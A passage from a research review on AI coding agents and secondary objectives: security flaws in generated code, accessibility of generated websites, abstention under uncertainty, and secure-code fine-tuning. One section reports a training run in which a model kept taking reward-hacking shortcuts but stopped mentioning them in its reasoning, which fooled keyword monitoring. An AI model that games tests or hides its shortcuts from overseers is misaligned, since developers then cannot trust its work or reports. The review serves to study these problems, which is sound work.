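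By March 24, 2026, the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix the radar could use, so it could trace at most about 11,200.

The radar also misses any tool that leaves no signature. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*) that Claude Code appears most often largely because it always signs its commits, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers removed most of the signatures, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates that the true total in open-source software is five to ten times what the radar detects.

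Omissions are also harder to trace, because when a fix only adds a missing check, there is no faulty line to start from. The method has to work from the surrounding code instead. Many of the precautions that models neglect are checks of this kind.

### Why the count is not a rate

The radar's monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could mean that AI-written code got worse, that there was more of it, or that people found more of its flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that published vulnerabilities of all kinds were running more than 46% above forecast because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

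A rate would need the amount of AI-written code as its denominator:

$$\text{vulnerability rate} = \frac{\text{vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced}}{\text{amount of AI-written code}}.$$

Rough substitutes can mislead in either direction. Zhao told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count of 78 cases is a lower bound and not a ratio. The cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a usable fix, while Zhao said that Claude Code alone wrote over 4% of public commits on GitHub in a recent month. Comparing those percentages directly would make AI-written code look several times safer than human code, even though many advisories concern code from before coding agents were common and public commits include many small projects that nobody audits.

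Larger studies of agents' commits can calculate how often problems occur, but they mostly measure ordinary bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' proposed changes were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. These results are evidence against a general decline in quality. They are much weaker evidence about security, because developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and a missing precaution can go unnoticed for years.

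Comparing AI code with human code is also getting harder. *LLMVul* (2026) searched 321,000 commits for signs of AI and found them in 2.2%, but the rest surely include AI code without those signs. *Agent or Human?* (2026) warns that human commits may have changed since assistants became available. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that studies of published code miss errors that someone caught before committing.

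AI tools also remove vulnerabilities. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a GitHub project with 1,700 stars in which a commit by Copilot introduced a command injection risk, which could let an attacker run commands on the machine. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed it. A full account of the effect on security would have to subtract such repairs from the vulnerabilities the tools introduce.

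### Whether published output feeds the neglect back

Fu and colleagues raise the possibility of a "vicious cycle" in which models learn from vulnerable code that earlier models wrote. Good evidence supports the first step, in which models pick up vulnerabilities from public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined a path traversal flaw that recurs across GitHub. In its tests, chatbots produced vulnerable code in 76 of 80 attempts when the prompt did not mention security. This does not establish whether the code chatbots write makes later models worse.

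The theory of imitation suggests that the cycle could go either way. Let h be the share of secure choices in human code, a the share of new training data that models wrote, and f(b) the share of secure choices that a model writes after training on data with base rate b. The base rate for the next model is then

$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-a)\,h + a\,f(b).$$

If models reproduce their base rate exactly, it stays the same from one generation to the next. But if half of the new data comes from models running at a temperature of 0.5, and 30% of human choices are secure, the base rate falls from 30% to 23% after one round and eventually settles near 17%. If 70% of human choices are secure, it rises to about 83% instead. Models usually avoid SQL injection but rarely avoid log injection, so their published code might make the first habit more common and the second rarer. Developers who repair code before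 publishing it, and AI companies that filter their training data, would raise the rate in both cases.

Direct measurements are scarce. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained a code model for ten generations, each on the output of the one before. The original model predicted the code of later generations less and less well, a sign that the code had drifted from the original data. The paper suggests that subtle bugs or vulnerabilities might follow, but it did not count them. The experiment also added no new human-written code between generations, which makes it a harsher test than real training.

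A faster feedback loop occurs within individual projects, where an agent later reads code it wrote itself. Perry and colleagues found that people who used the assistant's earlier output as a new prompt could replicate or magnify its security problems, and Sun and colleagues measured a large effect from similar insecure code elsewhere in a project. However, *SoK* reports that models shown a single piece of vulnerable code in a prompt did not learn to reproduce the flaw. One example may have less influence than code in the same project that already does nearly the same job.

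## Accessibility of generated websites

A website is accessible if people with disabilities can use it, including people who use a screen reader (a program that reads the page aloud) or only a keyboard. Like security, accessibility rarely affects whether a site works for the person who built it, so we can check whether models neglect it too.

Suppose a meal-planning site has one button for adding a recipe and another, showing only a picture of a bin, for removing one. A programmer could write them in either of these ways:

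```html
<!-- works with a mouse -->
<div onclick="addRecipe()">Add recipe</div>
<button onclick="removeRecipe()"><img src="bin.svg"></button>

<!-- also works with a keyboard and a screen reader -->
<button onclick="addRecipe()">Add recipe</button>
<button onclick="removeRecipe()"><img src="bin.svg" alt="Remove recipe"></button>
```

Both versions pass a test that clicks the two buttons. But in the first version, the Tab key skips the `div`, so someone who cannot use a mouse cannot add a recipe. The bin button has no label, so a blind visitor hears that there is a button but not what it does.

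Text also needs enough contrast with its background. The contrast ratio is

$$\frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05},$$

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter color and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Black on white has a ratio of 21, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5. A common light gray (`#999999`) on white reaches only about 2.8, while a darker gray (`#767676`) just passes. A designer with good eyesight may find both easy to read.

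These requirements come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes as a list of testable success criteria. Automatic checkers can test some of these criteria. For example, a checker can detect that an image has no alternative text, but it may not detect that the text is wrong. HTTP Archive, a project that crawls 17 million sites a month, reports that in a British government comparison, every popular checker detected less than half of the accessibility errors.

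### How accessible human-made pages are

The accessibility organization WebAIM runs its checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites every year. WebAIM (2025) detected failures on 94.8% of them, with an average of 51 errors per page. In 2026 the average rose to 56.1 and the share of pages with failures to 95.9%, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*. Some of the newer pages surely contain AI-written code, but the neglect predates coding assistants. Ott's *this still not for everyone* gives a failure rate of 97.8% for 2019.

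Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) lists the most common failures in the 2026 report as low-contrast text (83.9% of pages), images without alternative text (53.1%), and form fields without labels (51%).

These figures are shares of pages, and a page fails if a single element does. The average page had 1,257 elements in 2025 and, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*, 1,437 in 2026. Errors per element therefore fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%, while errors per page rose. WebAIM warns against judging a site by errors per element, because adding elements that serve only layout lowers the rate without removing any barriers.

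### Ninety websites from coding agents

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 complete websites, each a course catalog, a meal planner or a travel site with charts. The prompts described each site's required features, and the researchers supplied the data. They used three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max).

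A script then used each site as a visitor would, for example by creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan. Three automatic checkers examined the page at several stages, so they could find faults that appear only after someone opens a form or a menu. The script also tested whether the features worked.

Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations. The average site had 80 faulty elements. The table shows how many sites violated each of the most common criteria.

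| Requirement | Catalog (of 30) | Planner (of 30) | Travel (of 30) | All (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough text contrast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Controls have names and roles that software can read | 16 | 30 | 12 | 58 |
| Code reflects the visible structure | 15 | 17 | 5 | 37 |
| A control's name in the code includes its visible label | 17 | 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Page states its language | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
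| Everything works from the keyboard | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Images and charts have text alternatives | 2 | 2 | 17 | 21 |

Contrast failures affected an average of 63 elements per site, far more than any other problem. These came from fewer than 63 separate mistakes, because a site typically reuses a few colors, and one poor choice of gray can make every date, caption and secondary button fail. The language setting was missing from nearly every catalog and no other site, so the omission probably came from something specific to the catalog project, such as the documents it embedded.

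The result of zero accessible sites out of 90 sounds worse than it is. With several hundred elements on a site, even a careful developer would probably get at least one wrong, and nearly all human-made home pages fail too. Huq and colleagues' main measure is less strict:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{VP + CB}{2}\right)$$

VP is the share of elements with a violation, and CB is the share of checked criteria that the site violates at least once. The average score of 88.33 makes the sites look more accessible than they are. The reported averages imply that the checkers cover about 40 criteria, so a site where every element had poor contrast and nothing else was wrong would still score about 49.

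This study does not show whether the agents did better or worse than people, because Huq and colleagues did not have people build the same sites. Their counts also cannot be compared with WebAIM's, which come from running one checker on home pages only.

Scores differed significantly between models. Sonnet averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT 84.77. The researchers found no significant difference between the three agents or between high, medium and low reasoning effort. However, the effort comparison used only 27 sites, and scores for three runs of an identical set-up typically spanned 6.6 points, so it could have missed a small benefit from more reasoning.

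The researchers could read summaries of the model's reasoning for 81 of the sites, and for 39 of these sites the summaries mentioned accessibility at least once. The agents used about half of their actions to check their work, but they never checked accessibility. This resembles the security results, in which models sometimes described a defense and then left it out of the code.

### Giving agents an accessibility guide

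Agents can read a Skill, a file of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts to run. Huq and colleagues chose two of the 50 most popular accessibility Skills on GitHub. One was a general guide to auditing a site, and the other was a guide to contrast with three scripts for measuring it. They edited both so that agents would use them automatically after building a site, then reran 24 of the original set-ups with each.

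| | No guide | General guide | Contrast guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast violation | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens used (millions) | 2.84 | 4.36 | 4.01 |

Both guides improved accessibility significantly, although no site became fully accessible. They reduced contrast violations by about two thirds, and the difference between the guides was not significant. The general guide worked even though fewer than half of the agents that had it ran an accessibility check. It may have helped mainly by reminding agents of things they already knew, but it also contained explanations and sample code, so we cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the new information.

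The general guide lowered the functional score by 19 points, much as security instructions have sometimes made generated code less likely to work. The paper gives only averages, but the number of failed tests can be calculated from them. Each catalog had 17 tests, each planner 18 and each travel site 8. Of the 344 tests on the 24 sites, 11 failed without a guide, 17 with the contrast guide and 82 with the general guide. Five sites that failed every test (one catalog, three planners and one travel site) would account for 79 of those 82. The loss could therefore come from a few sites that broke completely rather than from small faults everywhere.

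This can also affect the accessibility scores, because if a site breaks early, the checkers may never reach its later pages and so miss the violations there. Some of the general guide's apparent benefit could come from broken features, just as a program that does nothing can pass a security test. The contrast guide is better evidence that instructions help, since the sites generated with it still mostly worked.

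Some repairs also created new barriers. Several agents that had the general guide gave buttons more descriptive names in the code that left out the words shown on the screen. The longer name may help a screen reader user, but someone who controls the computer by voice says the visible words, and the software may not find a button with that name.

Three blind testers tried one site from each project, built with and without the general guide. Their reports totalled 38 issues without the guide and 32 with it. The number of issues they reported did not closely follow the checkers' counts. The planner built without the guide had 15 faulty elements and each tester reported between 5 and 10 issues, whereas the travel site had 25 faulty elements and each tester reported only 2 or 3. One likely reason is that poor contrast, the most common fault overall, does not affect someone who listens to the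 page.

Built-in guidance can also help people who write code with an assistant. *CodeA11y* (2025) describes a GitHub Copilot extension that made novice developers significantly more likely to create accessible interfaces.

Models can also repair finished pages. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), a model reduced the average number of violations per page from 3.98 to 1.71 in one attempt. Letting it check its work and try again lowered the average only to 1.68. The paper suggests that the remaining problems depend on context missing from the page's code.

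### Where models do better than people

According to Huq and colleagues, earlier studies show that models write slightly more accessible code than people. One of these studies, by Suh and colleagues (2025), compared model-written pages with human-written ones. The models often did better on basic features such as contrast and alternative text, but handled ARIA poorly. ARIA is a set of attributes that tell screen readers what custom controls are and what state they are in. When prompted for accessibility, the models added more ARIA and made more mistakes with it.

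The majority effect described earlier can explain part of this. WebAIM found in 2025 that 81.5% of images on home pages had alternative text, so a model sampled at a low temperature should nearly always include it.

Models' difficulty with ARIA is harder to explain just by what most websites do. About 65% of the ARIA menus WebAIM found had the markup they needed, much the same as the share of form fields with labels. But only 4.5% of pages had such a menu, so models have seen far fewer examples of them. A menu also needs several attributes and keyboard controls that work together, while alternative text is a single attribute. Rarity and complexity could both make ARIA difficult, and the studies do not separate their effects.

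Copying the most common practice does not fully explain contrast failures either. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) examined 240 leading domains in an archive of the kind that AI companies use for training. Only about four in ten color pairings fell short of the contrast thresholds, yet all 90 of Huq and colleagues' sites had contrast failures. One possible reason is that contrast depends on two colors, which a programmer often sets in different parts of the code. Each color can be common and attractive while the combination is hard to read. A site also needs many combinations, and it has a contrast failure if any one of them falls short.

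A page should mark its main content so that screen reader users can jump straight to it. In 2025, 57.4% of home pages did not, which gives a rough human base rate. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, made an error with this marker on 164 of 300 requested pages, or about 55%. The two samples contain different kinds of pages, so the close match may be partly luck, but we would expect it from a model that reproduces the neglect in its data without adding to it.

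### Training models for accessibility

The 300-page test comes from *A11YN* (2025), in which Yoon, Cho and colleagues also trained that model to write accessible pages, using reinforcement learning on 6,800 web page requests. The model wrote six versions of each page, and the axe-core checker looked for accessibility violations. Pages with more violations, or more serious ones, earned a lower reward.

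| Violations on the 300 test pages | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content outside a marked region of the page | 894 | 143 | −84% |
| Main content not marked properly | 164 | 17 | −90% |
| Links without a readable name | 129 | 47 | −64% |
| Too little contrast | 702 | 418 | −40% |

Training reduced the overall inaccessibility rate, which adjusts for the amount of content, from 0.38 to 0.15. The much stronger models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had rates of 0.27 and 0.29. Suh and colleagues' method, which gives a model repeated feedback from a checker, reduced the untrained model's rate to 0.21. Later training can therefore instill a property that was rare in the original data, at least when a checker can measure it.

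Yoon and colleagues' trial shares a weakness with Improta and colleagues' data-cleaning experiment. In each, the tool that shaped the training also graded the output. GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance and relevance at 3.6 out of 5 both before and after training, which suggests that the model did not simply write worse pages. But the trial included no functional test, and Huq and colleagues' results show why one is needed.

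Contrast improved least, probably because fixing it means choosing suitable colors each time, while marking the main content means adding the same tag to every page. In *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair existing pages and found a smaller difference in the same direction. Their best model fixed 90.7% of contrast violations and about 98% of the others.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on only 500 pages, each corrected by hand in 7 to 10 minutes. This alone reduced the average number of violations that one model, Gemma 3, left on each page from 4.43 to 0.44. Letting the model try again with a checker's report reduced the average to 0.21. GPT-5, which was not fine-tuned, left an average of 1.68 when asked to repair the same pages. The same IBM checker guided the human corrections, produced the reports and graded the results, so these figures have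 the same weakness as Yoon and colleagues'.

It is also unclear how well the repairs preserved the original pages. The paper reports that its method kept the visual structure of 90% of them, but its results table gives about 2% for the best model. A survey provides better evidence that the repairs were acceptable, although it covered only 13 questions. People chose the trained model's version as the most faithful in 195 of 390 comparisons, against 119 for GPT-5 and 76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

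Such training trials are rare. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed research up to November 2025 and found that most studies prompted general-purpose models, often without involving people with disabilities in the evaluation. Accessibility is also easy to leave out of a reward. For example, *WebGen-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce websites that work and look good, the two qualities a sighted developer notices first. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) includes accessibility in its reward by multiplying a quality score by a factor based on the page's code.

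Researchers are also developing graders that can judge more than rule-based checkers can. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to find 19 kinds of design fault, including accessibility faults, in pictures of pages. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 36% to 84%. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) planted semantic faults, which automated tools miss, in pages and tested whether models could find them. The models found 80% to 92%. Both teams propose using their graders as rewards, which might teach a model to write accurate image descriptions rather than merely include them.

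## Honesty about what the model does not know

This section covers only two kinds of honest behavior, both of which researchers have measured. One is abstention, which means declining to answer because the question has no answer or the model does not know it. The other is reporting truthfully on its own work, such as admitting that a program passes its tests only through a shortcut. Both are secondary objectives, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives no credit for either.

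Factual accuracy is different from honesty about what a model does not know. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another gets 60 right and 4 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 36. The first is more accurate, but it gave a wrong answer all 20 times it lacked the right one, while the second did so 4 times out of 40. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, calls this proportion the hallucination rate and measures it separately from accuracy. An older benchmark, TruthfulQA, tested whether models repeat common misconceptions (*When Should LLMs Abstain?*, 2026), so a model can fail it by faithfully repeating what most people believe.

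Abstaining well requires judging both whether an answer is likely to be wrong and whether the question has an answer at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found in several small open models that these judgments need different signals. A model's uncertainty about its answer is the usual basis for abstaining, but it does not show whether the question has an answer, so a model can be confident about a question that rests on a false premise.

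### Why imitation gives little practice

Training text probably contains few admissions of ignorance, because people rarely write about facts they don't know, such as a stranger's birthday, and textbooks seldom include problems that nobody can solve. More admissions would not help much, because an author's "I don't know" reflects what the author knew. A model that copied it could say it doesn't know things it had learned from other text, and still answer questions on which it had learned nothing.

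Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that imitation can be expected to produce false statements even when the training data contains none. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays but has never seen this one will spread its probability across the days of the year. Sampling then produces one specific date, which is almost certainly wrong.

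Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. The test for this task is half true statements and half random plausible errors, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. Then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

where |V| is the number of true statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration. For an unseen birthday, the model can classify no better than chance, so the first term is close to 1. The second is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after imitation training, which agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that such models are mostly well calibrated.

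The bound also gives a rough forecast. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once is a standard estimate of the share missing from the data.

A model could avoid every error by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate its data very poorly. So imitation can make a model less reliable than its data, even if the people who wrote the data neglected nothing. Insecure code is different, because a model trained only on secure examples should mostly write secure code.

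### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays at random would, on average, make 364 false statements and still score one point more than a model that admits it doesn't know.

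Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess is then worth

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. But AA-Omniscience scores a wrong guess lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing, and want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

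This argument about incentives matters only to the extent that developers train or select models by right-or-wrong scores. Reinforcement learning can test it directly, because the same scores can serve as the reward.

### Training on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all solvable. They then tested the models on questions without answers, some mathematical and others from SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

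Abstention fell in every model after training, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. This is decay in the strict sense, but from a low starting point, because before training the models abstained on average on at most about a fifth of unanswerable questions.

Every training question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but ordinary training never rewarded that reply.

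Shi and colleagues then replaced some problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by removing or confusing a necessary fact. One original problem described consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, gave the average of those left after one was erased, and asked which number was missing. The altered version did not say where the numbers started. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture worked out that many answers were possible and said it didn't know.

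The reward for the mixture was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the problem is solvable and the answer is correct,}\\ 1 & \text{if the problem is unanswerable and the reply is "I don't know",}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of solvable school mathematics problems.

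| Model | Abstention, researchers' own test | Abstention, factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

Three of the models changed a great deal, even though o3-mini's alterations were imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the alterations and judged about 87% correct.

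The smallest model hardly recovered, but when 30% of the problems were unanswerable, its abstention rate rose to about 0.9. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows sometimes. If a model almost never says "I don't know", it rarely earns the reward for doing so, and a larger share of unanswerable problems gives it more chances. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect on any of the four models.

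### Whether the models abstained needlessly

A model can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by abstaining on everything. Shi and colleagues report accuracy on solvable problems, but not how often the models abstained on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still solved 85% of GSM8K, so it abstained on at most 15%. On harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, so it could have abstained on up to half of them.

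There is no such limit for factual questions, because the researchers used only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. They interpret the 0.99 as a sign that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but a model that had learned to abstain on anything outside mathematics would score just as well. Testing the model on SelfAware's answerable questions could have distinguished these explanations.

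The reward itself may encourage some needless abstention, since "I don't know" scores no worse than a wrong answer on a solvable problem. Suppose a model cannot tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones. If q is the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p is the chance that the model solves it if it is solvable, abstaining scores q on average and answering scores (1 − q)p. When 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model would do best to abstain whenever p is below 11%. When 50% are unanswerable, it would do best to abstain on every problem.

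Real models can partly tell them apart, so the effect should be weaker than this. Still, raising the share from 0% to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 0.55 to 0.45, and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured needless abstention and penalized it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 4,600 worked examples that included abstentions, then used reinforcement learning on problems from Shi and colleagues' set, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. It gained 0.3 points for saying so to an unanswerable one, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly explained what was missing. Under this reward, abstaining is worthwhile only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

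| Version of the 3B model | Correct on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full training, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
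| Full training, with the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The original model abstained twice as often on questions with answers as on questions without them, so its "I don't know" was misleading. Full training with the penalty reversed this pattern, and needless abstention rose by only 1.6 points.

Subtracting a model's rate of needless abstention from its rate of abstention on unanswerable questions gives a rough measure of how well it tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The difference was 47.7 points with the penalty and 46.2 without it, so the penalty mostly made the model less likely to abstain and barely changed its ability to recognize unanswerable questions. Five examples in the prompt already produced a difference of 36 points, which suggests that the original model had much of this ability but didn't use it.

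However, the version trained without unanswerable questions was 10 points more accurate on the answerable ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it, even though it almost never abstains.

Liang and colleagues drew most of their test questions from the same collections as their fine-tuning examples. The gains were also smaller on Abstain-QA, which they did not use in training. Abstention on its unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

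*KARL* (2026) addresses questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, using a reward that depends on the limits of the model's knowledge. Training with this reward reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% in Llama 3.1 and 20.3% in Qwen2.5 compared with prompting alone, and slightly improved accuracy. The same judge model graded the answers during training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect what that judge accepts.

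### Abstention in released models

Models that were not trained for these experiments also lose abstention. AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines many sets of questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes six reasons why some of its questions may have no answer, including missing context, false premises, facts nobody knows and outdated information. Each set also contains answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by always abstaining. According to the summary of the benchmark's results in *PhantomBench* (2026), fine-tuning models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

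Part of the problem is that models sometimes recognize that a question lacks necessary information and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to check other models' reasoning for this recognition. Open and commercial models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Reinforcement learning that included these questions raised the abstention rate of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model recognized the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14 cases out of 100 it recognized the gap and still answered.

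Gu, Li and colleagues nearly closed the gap between recognizing that a question is unanswerable and abstaining. They trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and the reward also required a model that wrote "unanswerable" to stop reasoning and abstain. This format makes the two almost a single step, which partly explains the near-perfect link between them.

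The newest models vary widely in how readily they admit not knowing an answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, without access to the papers. Each question came in two versions, one of which offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

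When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was among the options. But a model that never learned an obscure finding about the Arctic is honest to abstain, and it cannot tell when the right answer is missing. Astra's results suggest that many of its abstentions were honest in this way. Its overall score implies that, out of 100 questions with the right answer available, it abstained on 63, answered about 34 correctly and got about 3 wrong, so it was right about nine times in ten when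 it answered.

The results are less flattering in the other version, which leaves out the right answer. Astra abstained on 74 of the 100 questions and chose a wrong option on the other 26. On most of the questions it had answered correctly when the right answer was included, it apparently settled for the best remaining option. Language models wrote and checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

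### A penalty that reduced disclosure

The abstention experiments rewarded the honest reply itself. Penalizing the behavior that a model ought to disclose can instead make the model less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. Models sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. Google penalized these shortcuts, but in this run the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

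Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a fall in open discussion of shortcuts. Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

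If those features track the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. The words describing shortcuts became much rarer while the shortcuts themselves probably became more common, so anyone who monitored the model by searching for those words would have wrongly concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts.

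The penalty is a likely cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty had in effect rewarded the model for leaving out certain words, as a proxy for not taking shortcuts. Rewarding a model for passing a security scanner can fail in the same way.

The run does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training makes words less likely when a penalty follows them, whether or not the model represents anything as a secret. The reasoning was also not a report to a user, and the published figures cover only the reasoning. A model could leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still admit it in its final answer, or do the reverse. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

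The loss of disclosure still matters to developers, whatever the model's motive, because written reasoning is one of the few places where they can see a shortcut that the tests miss. Dragan and Popa use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

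## Restoring security by fine-tuning

The simplest way to fix a model that writes insecure code is to train it further on secure code. Developers can do this in several ways, and nearly all of them raise security scores. It is harder to tell whether the scores rise because the model writes more secure programs or only because it writes fewer working ones.

### Teaching the difference between two programs

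Plain fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with secure answers, making each token of the answer more probable. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with security. The two username lookups, for example, differ only near the end, so from the secure one the model mostly learns code that is also in the insecure one.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* measures how similarly fine-tuning on secure code and on vulnerable code changes a model's weights. The researchers used 803 tasks in Python, C or C++, each with a vulnerable and a secure solution. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the secure solutions and another on the vulnerable ones. In four Qwen and DeepSeek models, about 96% of the weights moved in the same direction in both copies. Most of the change therefore came from what the two sets of solutions had in common, probably including the format of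 the answers.

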